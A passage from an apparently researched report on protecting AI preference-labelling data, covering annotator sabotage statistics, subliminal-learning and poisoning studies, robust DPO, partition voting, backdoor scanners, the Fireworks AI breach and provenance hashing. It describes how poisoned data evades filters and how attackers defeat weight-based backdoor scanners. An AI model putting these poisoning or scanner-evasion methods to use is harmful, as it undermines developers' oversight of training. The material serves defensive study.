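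The vendor can also pay a second lawyer to label some of the same pairs. Suppose the saboteur labels 2,000 pairs, 200 of them about cleaning charges, and reverses 150 of those 200. A random recheck of 50 pairs has a 98% chance of including at least one reversed label. But if honest lawyers disagree on 10% of pairs, the second lawyer will disagree with about five of an honest lawyer's 50 labels and about eight of the saboteur's. If the vendor investigated everyone with eight or more disagreements, it would catch the saboteur 56% of the time and also investigate 12% of its honest lawyers.

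Rechecking 500 pairs would clearly distinguish a saboteur, with about 80 mismatches, from an honest lawyer, with about 50, but it would cost $15,000 per annotator. Choosing the pairs more carefully is cheaper. If the 2,000 pairs cover ten topics equally, the vendor can recheck ten from each and investigate when any topic has five or more mismatches. This takes 100 rechecks, catches the saboteur about 95% of the time and wrongly flags fewer than 2% of honest lawyers. However, it depends on the vendor dividing up the topics the same way the attacker did. If the saboteur instead reverses labels wherever a pair names the letting agency, the mismatches are again spread across topics, and a recheck that happens to leave out the affected pairs won't detect the attack.

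Agreement statistics summarise such rechecks in one number. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people guessing between two responses agree half the time, so the honest lawyers' 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80. The saboteur agrees with the second lawyer on 84% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.68, which is still substantial agreement by the usual rules of thumb.

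In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate annotators' reliability without knowing any correct answers. Their method starts from the majority's answer to each item and estimates how often each annotator departs from it. It then recounts the votes, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. For a choice between two responses, with errors equally likely in either direction, the weight is the log-odds that the annotator is right. A lawyer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one lawyer of the first kind can outvote five of the second. The saboteur, who is right about 84% of the time, would keep three-quarters of an honest lawyer's weight, even on cleaning charges. The method also needs several labels for each pair. Using three lawyers per pair would raise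 the cost of the legal dataset from $3 million to $9 million, and two of the three could collude.

Models of annotators are usually designed to detect carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), for example, assumes that an annotator either judges a pair carefully or picks at random, whereas a saboteur judges carefully and then sometimes records the opposite. Dropping inconsistent annotators can also distort honest data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) left out the most inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, and the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some developers have filtered annotators very little. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic did not select workers by agreement in its 2022 research on preference training and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

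### Filtering the dataset

Dataset filters search for examples that may be poisoned. Word counts can reveal a meaningless trigger string, and duplicate detectors can find a slanted paragraph that an attacker pasted into 100 answers. Outlier filters compute an embedding for each example and remove examples whose embeddings are far from the rest. A developer can also have a language model read every example and flag suspicious ones.

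*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences that work on the data. Against an older backdoor that relied on the string "BadMagick", word counts and a judge model each caught every poisoned example. On a clean dataset, the word counts flagged 3.6% of examples and the judge flagged 7.8%.

These filters detect poisoned data by its visible signs, and accurate answers about real disputes may have none. Research on subliminal learning shows that training on text unrelated to the attacker's aim can still change a model.

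### Harmless-looking data that carries a trait

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. They told a teacher model to love an animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers that remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than before, though the data mentioned no animals.

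The original effect required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. When an identical model learns to pick those numbers, it can also take on part of the change that produced them. A different model doesn't have the same link between cats and numbers. Draganov and colleagues note that the effect fell almost to zero when a Qwen model was trained on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

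Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, later found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. It also depended on the standing instructions at the top of the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the instructions from its training and in 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning.

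The effect also occurs when the training data is ordinary text rather than numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a favourite animal to paraphrase ordinary text. They filtered the paraphrases strictly for faithfulness, but the preference for that animal still rose by up to 19 percentage points in a student trained on them. This happened even when the text contradicted the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated the paraphrasing result with a Llama model.

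Draganov and colleagues also got around the need for a shared base model. They told Google's Gemma 3 to write short answers to 52,000 ordinary instructions while feeling warmly about a chosen person, country or religion. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. Training on the remaining answers, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion, still changed other companies' models. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite leader, country or religion. After training on clean data, it almost never named the target.

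| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Examples removed by a judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The word counts and judges each flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. Four outlier filters also failed. Even a classifier trained on real poisoned examples stopped only the attack that promoted Stalin. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

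One annotator could not do this alone, because success depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of examples, and most of the datasets were entirely poisoned. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, planted backdoors with a near-constant number of examples. A vendor could do it by secretly writing all its "expert" answers with one model, and so could whoever controlled a chatbot that many annotators were pasting from. A developer can reduce the risk by mixing data from independent sources.

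### Tracing a behaviour to its source

A developer that notices strange behaviour can use attribution methods to trace it to the training data. These methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer, usually by comparing the direction in which the example pushed the weights with the direction that makes the answer more likely. If the chatbot sides with the letting agency, the highest-ranked examples might include the 100 that name the agency. But the developer has to notice the behaviour first, which a backdoor makes unlikely.

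Subliminal data also makes the results of a trace hard to interpret. A reviewer would see a list of numbers, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that the connection between the data and the behaviour would be unclear even if the trace were correct.

A newer approach does not require suspicious behaviour as a starting point. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for a written instruction that, if given to the model that produced the dataset, would explain the data. In the standard number experiment, their method reliably produced instructions that named the teacher's trait. It also detected effects hidden in real preference data. Developers could run this kind of search before training, though nobody seems to have tried it on a commercial dataset.

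### Training that tolerates reversed labels

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* adapts DPO, which trains a chatbot directly on preference pairs, to guard against deliberately reversed labels. The developer chooses K, the largest number of reversed labels to guard against. The method scores each pair by how much a reversal could affect training. This score depends on how different the two responses are, not on which one the annotator picked. The method then drops the K highest-scoring pairs without trying to identify the false labels. A gentler version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

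If at most K of the N labels are false, the false ones that remain can shift the average training step by no more than

K × δ / (N − K)

where δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. The paper adds a second limit for the error caused by dropping honest pairs, and the two together cap how far the finished model can be from one trained on clean labels. The guarantee covers only the simplified form of DPO that Yang and colleagues used to analyse attacks, and assumes that training never moves the weights beyond a fixed distance. It fails if the attacker reverses more than K labels.

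The main experiment used 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit and reversed 48,000 of them, or 30%. The table shows how much each model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean labels, with zero meaning no difference. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

| Training method | Random reversals | Highest-scoring pairs reversed | Reversals chosen to reach a target |
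|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Dropping pairs | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty alone | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Dropping pairs and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| A correction for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Dropping pairs worked very well when the attacker had reversed exactly the pairs that the method drops. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the reversed pairs, along with many honest ones, and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Most of the improvement there came from the penalty. An existing method designed for changes in the population of users scored 0.103, better than all the others. The correction for random errors worked best against random errors but was by far the worst against the targeted attack, so a developer needs some idea of which of the two it faces.

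The defence also works poorly against small attacks. In a smaller test on the same data with 5% of labels reversed, the versions with the penalty ended up further from the clean model than ordinary DPO (0.030 against 0.015). The letting agency's 150 reversals are a much smaller share, 0.15% of the legal dataset. The scores also average over many prompts, so a change confined to cleaning charges would barely affect them.

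### Partition voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence whose guarantee holds for any kind of model. The developer splits the dataset into separate groups, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group based on its content. An added example can therefore change only one model's vote.

Suppose 50 models vote on which answer to the tenant is better, and A wins by 36 to 14. Ten poisoned examples can move at most ten votes, which would leave A ahead by 26 to 24. An eleventh could produce a tie, so the vote is safe against ten added examples, or eleven if the developer breaks ties in favour of A. Altering an existing example can change two votes, because the altered text may belong in a different group, so the vote is safe against only five alterations. If the grouping rule ignores labels, an example with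 a reversed label stays in its group and can change only one vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors that an attacker plants through training data.

This gives more protection on easier tasks. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test results against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. A follow-up, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models. Better voting schemes may not add much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient models is already within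 a constant factor of the best possible defence.

The guarantee assumes that one poisoned example can corrupt a model, which is very pessimistic for language models. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results implies that planting a backdoor in a model trained on 2,000 examples takes about 30 poisoned examples, so corrupting 11 such models would take around 330.

The main obstacle to voting is that 50 chatbots need 50 times the memory and computing power of one for every answer. Each chatbot also learns from only 2,000 of the 100,000 examples. And because chatbots write free text, 50 good answers to the tenant might all be worded differently, leaving no matching answers to count. Voting suits reward models better, since they only have to pick the better of two answers and can be much smaller than the chatbot.

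### Searching the finished model for backdoors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on hidden triggers in AI models from 2020. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of detecting them. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, and is fast but becomes much less reliable as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It did better on larger models but needed much more computation. Both methods can flag models that nobody attacked, because ordinary training sometimes produces accidental triggers.

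Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for triggers by running the model. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model with its chat-format markers and collects the output. It then tests fragments of that output as possible triggers. A real trigger draws most of the model's attention and makes its answer unusually predictable. Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner need not find the exact phrase.

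Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each word fragment in the vocabulary. It then compares these scores with those of at least five clean fine-tuned models, because all fine-tuning of the same base amplifies some of the same fragments. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first of 49,152 fragments.

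Someone who can only chat with a model has fewer ways to check it for poisoning. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed a model's answers back to it as new prompts. Draganov and colleagues asked each of their poisoned models about its favourite things and had a judge look for odd answers.

| Method | Backdoors or bias found | False alarms |
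|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, as Khilar reports its results | 36 of 41 models | None |
| Khilar's weight comparison | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Feeding answers back | 7.0% of attempts on the best-performing model | 0.17% of attempts on clean models |
| Direct questions | 100% of tests on models with an open bias | 30% of tests on a clean model |

The false-alarm figures are the weakest part of this evidence. Even a method that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none in a test of six. An earlier version of Khilar's method flagged two of the six. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which covers models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, reports false-alarm rates of 5.2 to 7.6% on clean models. Even a much lower rate would be a problem if poisoned models are rare. If one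 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models raises about ten false alarms for every backdoored model.

Each method also has limits. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and says that its scanner needs the weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely had anything to do with it. The researchers did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but a trigger that is a manner of speaking probably shows up less in a model's output than a fixed phrase does. Direct questions worked much less well once Draganov and colleagues made the bias depend on a trigger.

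Khilar's main tests used models with well under a billion parameters. Two attacks defeated the method completely without weakening the backdoor. In one, the attacker left the early layers out of the poisoning and filled them with random noise of a normal size. In the other, the attacker trained the model to minimise the scanner's score alongside its usual objective. Both attacks require control of the training, which an attacker who only supplies data does not have. The method may therefore be more useful to a developer checking a model it trained on bought data than to one checking a model it downloaded.

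### Removing a backdoor

Finding a trigger does not show how to remove it. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly reports that the internal features that almost perfectly identified a trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour it set off, although switching off other features did suppress that behaviour.

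Clean fine-tuning removed some backdoors in experiments by Souly and colleagues but barely affected the one that Hu, Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining. *BackFlush* (2026) reports a stronger result from a method that reduced attack success from 95–99% to under 1% for several types of trigger and left the models writing normally. The method detects backdoored models by trying to plant another backdoor, which a compromised model learns more easily than a clean one.

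A low attack success rate on known triggers does not rule out other triggers. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since a developer cannot be certain that a treated model is clean. Retraining from an earlier, trusted version without the suspect examples is safer, but the developer needs to know which annotator or vendor supplied each example.

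## How access to labelled data is controlled

Tests for poisoned data miss careful attackers, and nobody can recall a copied file, so security depends heavily on who can access the data. The controls are standard in computer security, and most cost little compared with the data they protect. They work best against an outsider with a stolen password and worst against annotators, who have to see an example to label it. They also depend on every company that holds credentials for the data. Uber, Cursor and Notion lost data in the autumn of 2026 after intruders misused credentials at a shared supplier.

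### Ordinary controls

| Control | Route it closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (each account opens only what its job requires) | A reviewer's stolen password opens the whole project | People wait for access |
| A separate store for each client | One administrator's login opens several rivals' orders | Duplicate administration |
| Short-lived keys that open one folder | A key copied last year still works, or opens far more than its owner intended | Engineering time; jobs stop when a renewal fails |
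| Pinned and verified software | A tampered update installs automatically | Security fixes arrive later |
| Encryption | Someone steals a disk or intercepts a transfer | Very little, unless the owner loses the key |
| Download limits | One account copies everything | Exceptions for genuine bulk transfers |
| Logs with alerts | An intruder stays for days unnoticed | Staff time spent on false alarms |
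| Two-person approval | One person alters labels or guidelines | Slower corrections |

A download limit measured in gigabytes would not protect the invented legal dataset, because all 100,000 preference pairs fit into about 600 megabytes. A limit on the number of pairs works much better. A lawyer who spends 20 minutes on each pair opens about 24 in an eight-hour day. If the software limited each annotator's account to 50 pairs a day, someone with a stolen login would need 2,000 days to copy the whole dataset. However, the developer's engineers need the whole file at once, so at least one account must be able to export it, and that account needs the strictest protection.

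Encryption makes a stolen disk unreadable, but the storage service decrypts the files for anyone who logs in with valid credentials. Short-lived access keys limit how long an intruder can use stolen credentials, unless the intruder controls the machine that requests new keys.

The breach that Mercor confirmed to Fortune came from malicious LiteLLM releases, which attackers uploaded with the project's own credentials. Checking who published the releases would therefore not have caught them. Waiting a few days before installing any new release would have kept them out, because PyPI withdrew them in under an hour. Waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer, so someone has to decide which fixes are too urgent to delay.

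Having a second lawyer approve every choice in the legal dataset would double the cost of labelling, but having one approve only later changes is far cheaper. If reviewers correct 1% of the pairs, checking those corrections takes about 330 hours and costs $30,000. Changes to the guidelines are rarer and affect every later pair, so a vendor should start by requiring approval for those. Requiring a second person to approve changes would have stopped a stranger from rewriting one of Scale AI's openly editable documents. But it doesn't catch a lawyer whose original choice is wrong, and it may not catch a harmful edit that sounds sensible, like those in the rubric experiment by Ding and colleagues.

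### Measures particular to labelling

A vendor can divide a task so that no annotator sees all of it. This works well for pictures, where a worker can outline a sofa without seeing the rest of the room, but badly for legal advice. A lawyer who sees only the paragraph about the carpet may pick the worse response because they cannot see that it gets the length of the tenancy wrong. Assigning whole pairs of responses to annotators at random reduces quality less and also makes it harder to sabotage a single topic, although a specialist in cleaning charges would no longer get all the questions about them.

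Hiding the client's name from annotators costs very little, but they often work it out. It can also hide conflicts of interest. A lawyer working as an annotator who doesn't know who is buying the work cannot disclose that she also advises one of the buyer's competitors.

Removing personal details protects the people in the data even after a theft. Software can replace names and account numbers automatically, but it sometimes removes too much or too little. If it deletes the country from a tenant's legal question, no lawyer can answer it. If 1,000 prompts in a dataset of 100,000 contain sensitive details and the software cleans 99% of them, ten still expose someone, and one working password may be enough to let an intruder in.

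With a remote desktop, the annotator sees the screen of a computer that the vendor runs elsewhere. The files stay on that computer, and the vendor can switch off copying and printing. If each desktop rents for $50 a month and the lawyers work 20 hours a week, desktops for the whole legal order would cost about $19,000. A slow connection could cost more than the rent. If it added one minute to each 20-minute task, the lawyers' bill would rise by 5%, or $150,000.

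None of these controls stops an annotator from photographing the screen with a phone. A secured site can prevent this if guards keep phones out of the room, but then the vendor can hire only people willing to travel there. That may be acceptable for drawing boxes around furniture, but it rules out most of the hospital consultants and barristers who label for two hours in the evening, and whose judgement the buyer is paying for. Even without a photograph, workers can describe what they saw, as Sama's annotators did with the footage from Meta's glasses.

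### The Fireworks AI incident

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other companies and provides tools for developing their own models. Its customers give it datasets and access keys much as a labelling vendor's customers do, though Fireworks is not a labelling vendor. It has more than 10,000 customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

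On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's two public bulletins. In the first, Fireworks said the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, where some customers kept keys and tokens, but said it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' datasets. By 9 November it had found that the losses included account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights.

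Some of the damage came from a second attack. On 23 October intruders attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used it to reach those machines. Fireworks links the attack to a financially motivated group that resells stolen access to language models. Such access can be lucrative, and Greig reports that the security firm Mandiant has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. The thieves may therefore have been more interested in running models at other people's expense than in training data, but they also took datasets. Fireworks has not explained how they first obtained its credentials.

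**Uber.** On 7 October, a day after Fireworks noticed the misuse, someone used a supplier's credentials to read Uber's data. Uber's notice did not name the supplier, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks. The supplier told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut its connections, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). The intruder obtained images of driving licences, along with names, addresses and dates of birth. The breach affected 149,346 people, according to Lilly's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026). Uber said it had found no misuse of the data.

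The data was in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the supplier. Mercor credits keeping data on the customer's own platform with limiting its own breach, but this did not protect the data here once an unauthorised person had the supplier's login. David notes that Uber's alerts on the environment never went off. Because the credentials were valid, an alert would have had to detect something else, such as an unusual location or an unusually large number of files.

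The case closest to labelled data is that of Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage folder of coding agent traces (records of an AI's work on programming tasks), which it was allowed to use for training. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the intruder used this key to copy traces, a small number of which still contained users' credentials. Those credentials gave access to some of Cursor's office software, old source code and customer support records.

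On 29 October the intruder used another stolen credential to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store where Cursor's users download add-ons. It stayed there for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, said that at most 5,000 users were affected. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials in the exposed traces, but the failure to remove those credentials from the training data led to malware for possibly thousands of people.

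Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to sort its users' AI chats by type. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks contacted the company on the evening of 2 November about a small set of stolen data, which turned out to include synthetic test data but no customer data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its files at Fireworks a day later. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customers' data, and the final set of stolen data included chat transcripts from under 1% of Notion's workspaces.

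Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep this data, but *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Notion's statement that the data "was retained". Most of the transcripts were not labelled with their author or workspace, which must have protected many people. But users had typed secrets into the chats, and Notion later reported that keys to other companies' services had been exposed, according to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026).

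David points out that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three cases. The lessons don't depend on the answer.

| Customer | What reduced the harm | What would probably have reduced it further |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Cutting the connection on the day of the warning | An earlier warning; deleting licence pictures after use; alerts on unusual reading |
| Cursor | A key that could read but not write | Removing credentials before sharing; a key that works only from the supplier's network |
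| Notion | Removing users' and workspaces' names from most chats | Proof of deletion; removing keys from the text |

Cursor's key was read-only, which probably prevented the intruders from altering traces intended for training. Researchers have planted backdoors with a few dozen examples. Cursor has since restricted suppliers' credentials, where it can, so that they work only from their intended locations. That would not stop an intruder working from inside the supplier's network, and the public accounts do not make clear where these intruders were working from.

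Earlier warnings might have been the easiest improvement. If Fireworks had told every customer on 6 October to cancel Fireworks' access, Uber would have had a day to act before the theft. A supplier might wait because it may not yet know who is at risk, and because thousands of customers would have to interrupt their work. A buyer can settle this in advance by requiring notice of any suspected misuse within hours and by practising the disconnection, which Notion completed overnight.

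### Official guidance

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published a joint guide, *AI Data Security*. It recommends recording where data came from, sorting it by sensitivity and setting access accordingly, encrypting it in storage and in transit, digitally signing approved versions, deleting data securely and repeating the risk assessment regularly. A digital signature can be used to detect labels changed after the vendor approved a file, but not labels that an annotator deliberately falsified before approval, because the vendor would have signed the file with the false labels in it.

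The agencies also advise generally treating an AI system's output as no less sensitive than the data that went in. This makes sense for a reward model that scores confidential legal answers inside a company. A developer can hardly apply it to a public chatbot, even though fine-tuned models sometimes repeat their training examples. The guide mostly covers files and the systems that hold them, and it gives a vendor much less help with hundreds of freelancers who must read the files to do their jobs.

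NIST, the US standards institute, is writing more detailed guidance in the form of control overlays for AI systems. Each overlay selects relevant items from NIST's general catalogue of security controls and adapts them to one use. In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay. The developer overlay is the most relevant to labelled data because it covers the people who build and train models. A buyer who wants precise contract terms now can use the general catalogue, but has to choose the relevant controls without an overlay.

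Public discussion of AI security has concentrated on model weights. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, for example, sets out five levels of protection for them. A developer could follow it closely and still leave its preference pairs with a vendor whose workers share passwords. In April 2025 the European standards body ETSI published broader baseline requirements for AI security, which build on a British government code of practice. They include keeping an inventory of AI assets and protecting training and test data, as well as models, from unauthorised access. A company that meets these minimum requirements may still be unprepared for a determined intruder or a bribed annotator.

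### Monitoring annotators

Some vendors also run monitoring software on annotators' own computers. It can help show that a person did the work, and it may catch someone pasting confidential prompts into a chatbot. But an annotator can switch it off, as Mercor's retail specialist did.

Some of the contractors suing Mercor accuse it of monitoring their computers and sharing the results with clients (Bindley, 2026, in *USA*, an extract from the Wall Street Journal). One suit also alleges that Mercor broke federal rules by giving applicants' background checks to its partners. Mercor disputes the claims and says it will present the facts at the appropriate time.

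In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed complaints about how Scale AI's labelling platform, Outlier, tracks its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Зачем Big Tech знать, над чем вы работаете?* (2026). The complaints alone do not establish that the tracking is unlawful. Under European data protection law, employers can justify some monitoring to prevent leaks, but they may collect only the data needed for that purpose. A vendor could defend a log of which preference pairs an annotator opened much more easily than continuous screenshots of the annotator's home computer.

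Those screenshots are also a security problem. Bindley reports that the material exposed in the Mercor breach allegedly included screenshots of workers' computers. If a monitoring program took one screenshot every five minutes during the legal project, it would produce about 400,000, or four for each pair. Many would show the question, both responses and perhaps the lawyer's choice. The vendor would then have a second copy of much of the dataset, possibly on another company's servers and not covered by the controls on the original.

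Screenshots can also mix confidential information from different clients. Many annotators work for several vendors, and a program that keeps running between tasks may capture a rival's instructions, or personal information such as a medical appointment or a bank balance.

A vendor can get much of the benefit with less intrusion by recording only what happens inside the remote desktop and deleting the recordings quickly. If the legal project ran for six months and the vendor kept screenshots for a week, an intruder would find about 15,000 of them instead of as many as 400,000. Quick deletion would leave the vendor with less evidence if it discovered a saboteur months later, though it could keep the much smaller log of who opened and changed each pair. Because it recorded only the remote desktop, the vendor would also not detect an annotator who read a prompt there and retyped it into a chatbot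 on another machine.

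## How the origin of a dataset is recorded and checked

A developer can check within seconds that nobody has changed its labelled data since the vendor approved it, using methods that are decades old and cost almost nothing. These methods do not show whether the annotators labelled the data honestly. The record of where a public dataset came from (its provenance) also often disappears when people copy and repackage the data.

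### Hashes, trees, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. SHA-256, a widely used kind, produces a 64-character code from data of any size. The same data always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data that share one. If a vendor hashes the prompt, both responses and the label as a single record, changing the label from B to A changes the code. The record should also include some random characters. Without them, someone who knew the prompt and both responses could hash them with each possible label and learn the lawyer's choice by seeing which result matched the vendor's code.

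A hash tree reduces the whole dataset to one code, called the root. A program joins the preference pairs' hash codes two at a time, hashes each couple, and repeats this until one code remains. For the invented legal dataset of 100,000 preference pairs, this takes 17 rounds. Changing any preference pair changes the root. The vendor can prove to an auditor that one preference pair belongs to the dataset by showing that pair and 17 codes, without revealing the other 99,999 pairs. A developer that holds the whole file could detect changes just as well with a plain list of hashes.

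An intruder who alters a label can also recalculate the hashes, including the root, so the vendor's data manager digitally signs the root with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with the secret key. An intruder without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for a new root.

The last part is an append-only log in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone rewrites an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A vendor with the only copy could still rebuild the whole log, so the buyer should keep its own record of the latest hash.

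### One preference pair from labelling to training

Suppose the lawyer comparing the two answers about the worn carpet means to pick B but clicks A.

| Date | Event | What goes into the log | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The lawyer clicks A | Hash of the pair with label A, the time, and the version of the instructions | The lawyer's account |
| 4 March | A reviewer rejects the choice | The decision, the reason and the hash of the pair | The reviewer |
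| 5 March | The lawyer changes A to B | The old hash, the new hash and the reason | The lawyer's account and the reviewer |
| 12 March | The vendor delivers the dataset | The root of all 100,000 pairs | The vendor's data manager |
| 20 March | The developer trains a model | The root, the filters used and the name of the training run | The developer's engineer |

Logging the version of the labelling instructions lets the vendor find every label made under a faulty version. The vendor records each correction as a new entry, so the original mistake stays visible. *AI Data Security*, the joint guide from the NSA, CISA and other agencies, recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision, and that the history be kept in a signed, append-only ledger. This advice specifically covers data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses preference pairs.

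On 2 April an intruder with a database password changes the label from B back to A. Before the next training run, the developer's software recalculates the root and finds that it does not match the signed one. The NSA guide advises aborting the run and auditing the database. The engineers compare the individual hashes and find the altered pair. Its last signed entry has the label B, and no later entry records the change. They also know that the model they trained in March learned from the correct label.

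The check would miss the same change if the intruder made it through the labelling software with a stolen login, because the software would sign it as an ordinary correction. Someone reading the log might still wonder why one account corrected 150 labels on cleaning charges in one evening. An engineer who controls the loading code could reverse labels after the check, once the data is in the computer's memory.

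### Web datasets that changed after checking

The makers of large public image datasets often published a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture, because distributing the pictures themselves would have been expensive and legally risky. Each user then downloaded the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that when the owner of a website lets its domain name lapse, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The dataset keeps the original captions, so later users download the new pictures with captions written for the old ones.

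An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60. When researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, the model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" recommended publishing a SHA-256 hash of every picture so that anyone who downloads it can check whether it has changed, and the maintainers of six datasets now do this. But the hash changes whether an attacker has replaced the picture or the website has only resized it. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, presumably almost all of them harmless. Looser hashes that tolerate resizing would keep many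 of these, but an attacker can design a different picture that passes the check.

Hashes also give no protection unless someone checks them. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that almost none of the download scripts checked them.

A commercial dataset that arrives as one file does not depend on web pages that may change after they were checked, but an RL environment that loads live pages does. A hash only shows whether a file has changed since the hash was taken, so it can't detect bad text that was already there. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that someone who edited articles just before Wikipedia's regular public snapshots could have got bad text into 6.5% of its English articles. Volunteers might have removed the text an hour later, but every copy of the snapshot would have kept it and passed the hash check.

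### What current schemes record

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of mostly large companies, published provenance standards in July 2024. American Express, Pfizer and Walmart helped write them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes a trial of the standards in IBM's process for approving new datasets. The standards body OASIS has since taken them up and invited public comment on a draft until June (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

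Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, is much more common. It describes a dataset in a form that software can read. *Croissant Baker* (2026) lists what the description contains, including the dataset's licence, creators, files, fields and labels. MLCommons (2026) announced that version 1.1 can also trace a single record back to its sources and name the people or software that processed it. In the legal dataset, this information could link the tenant's question to the lawyer, the review and the correction.

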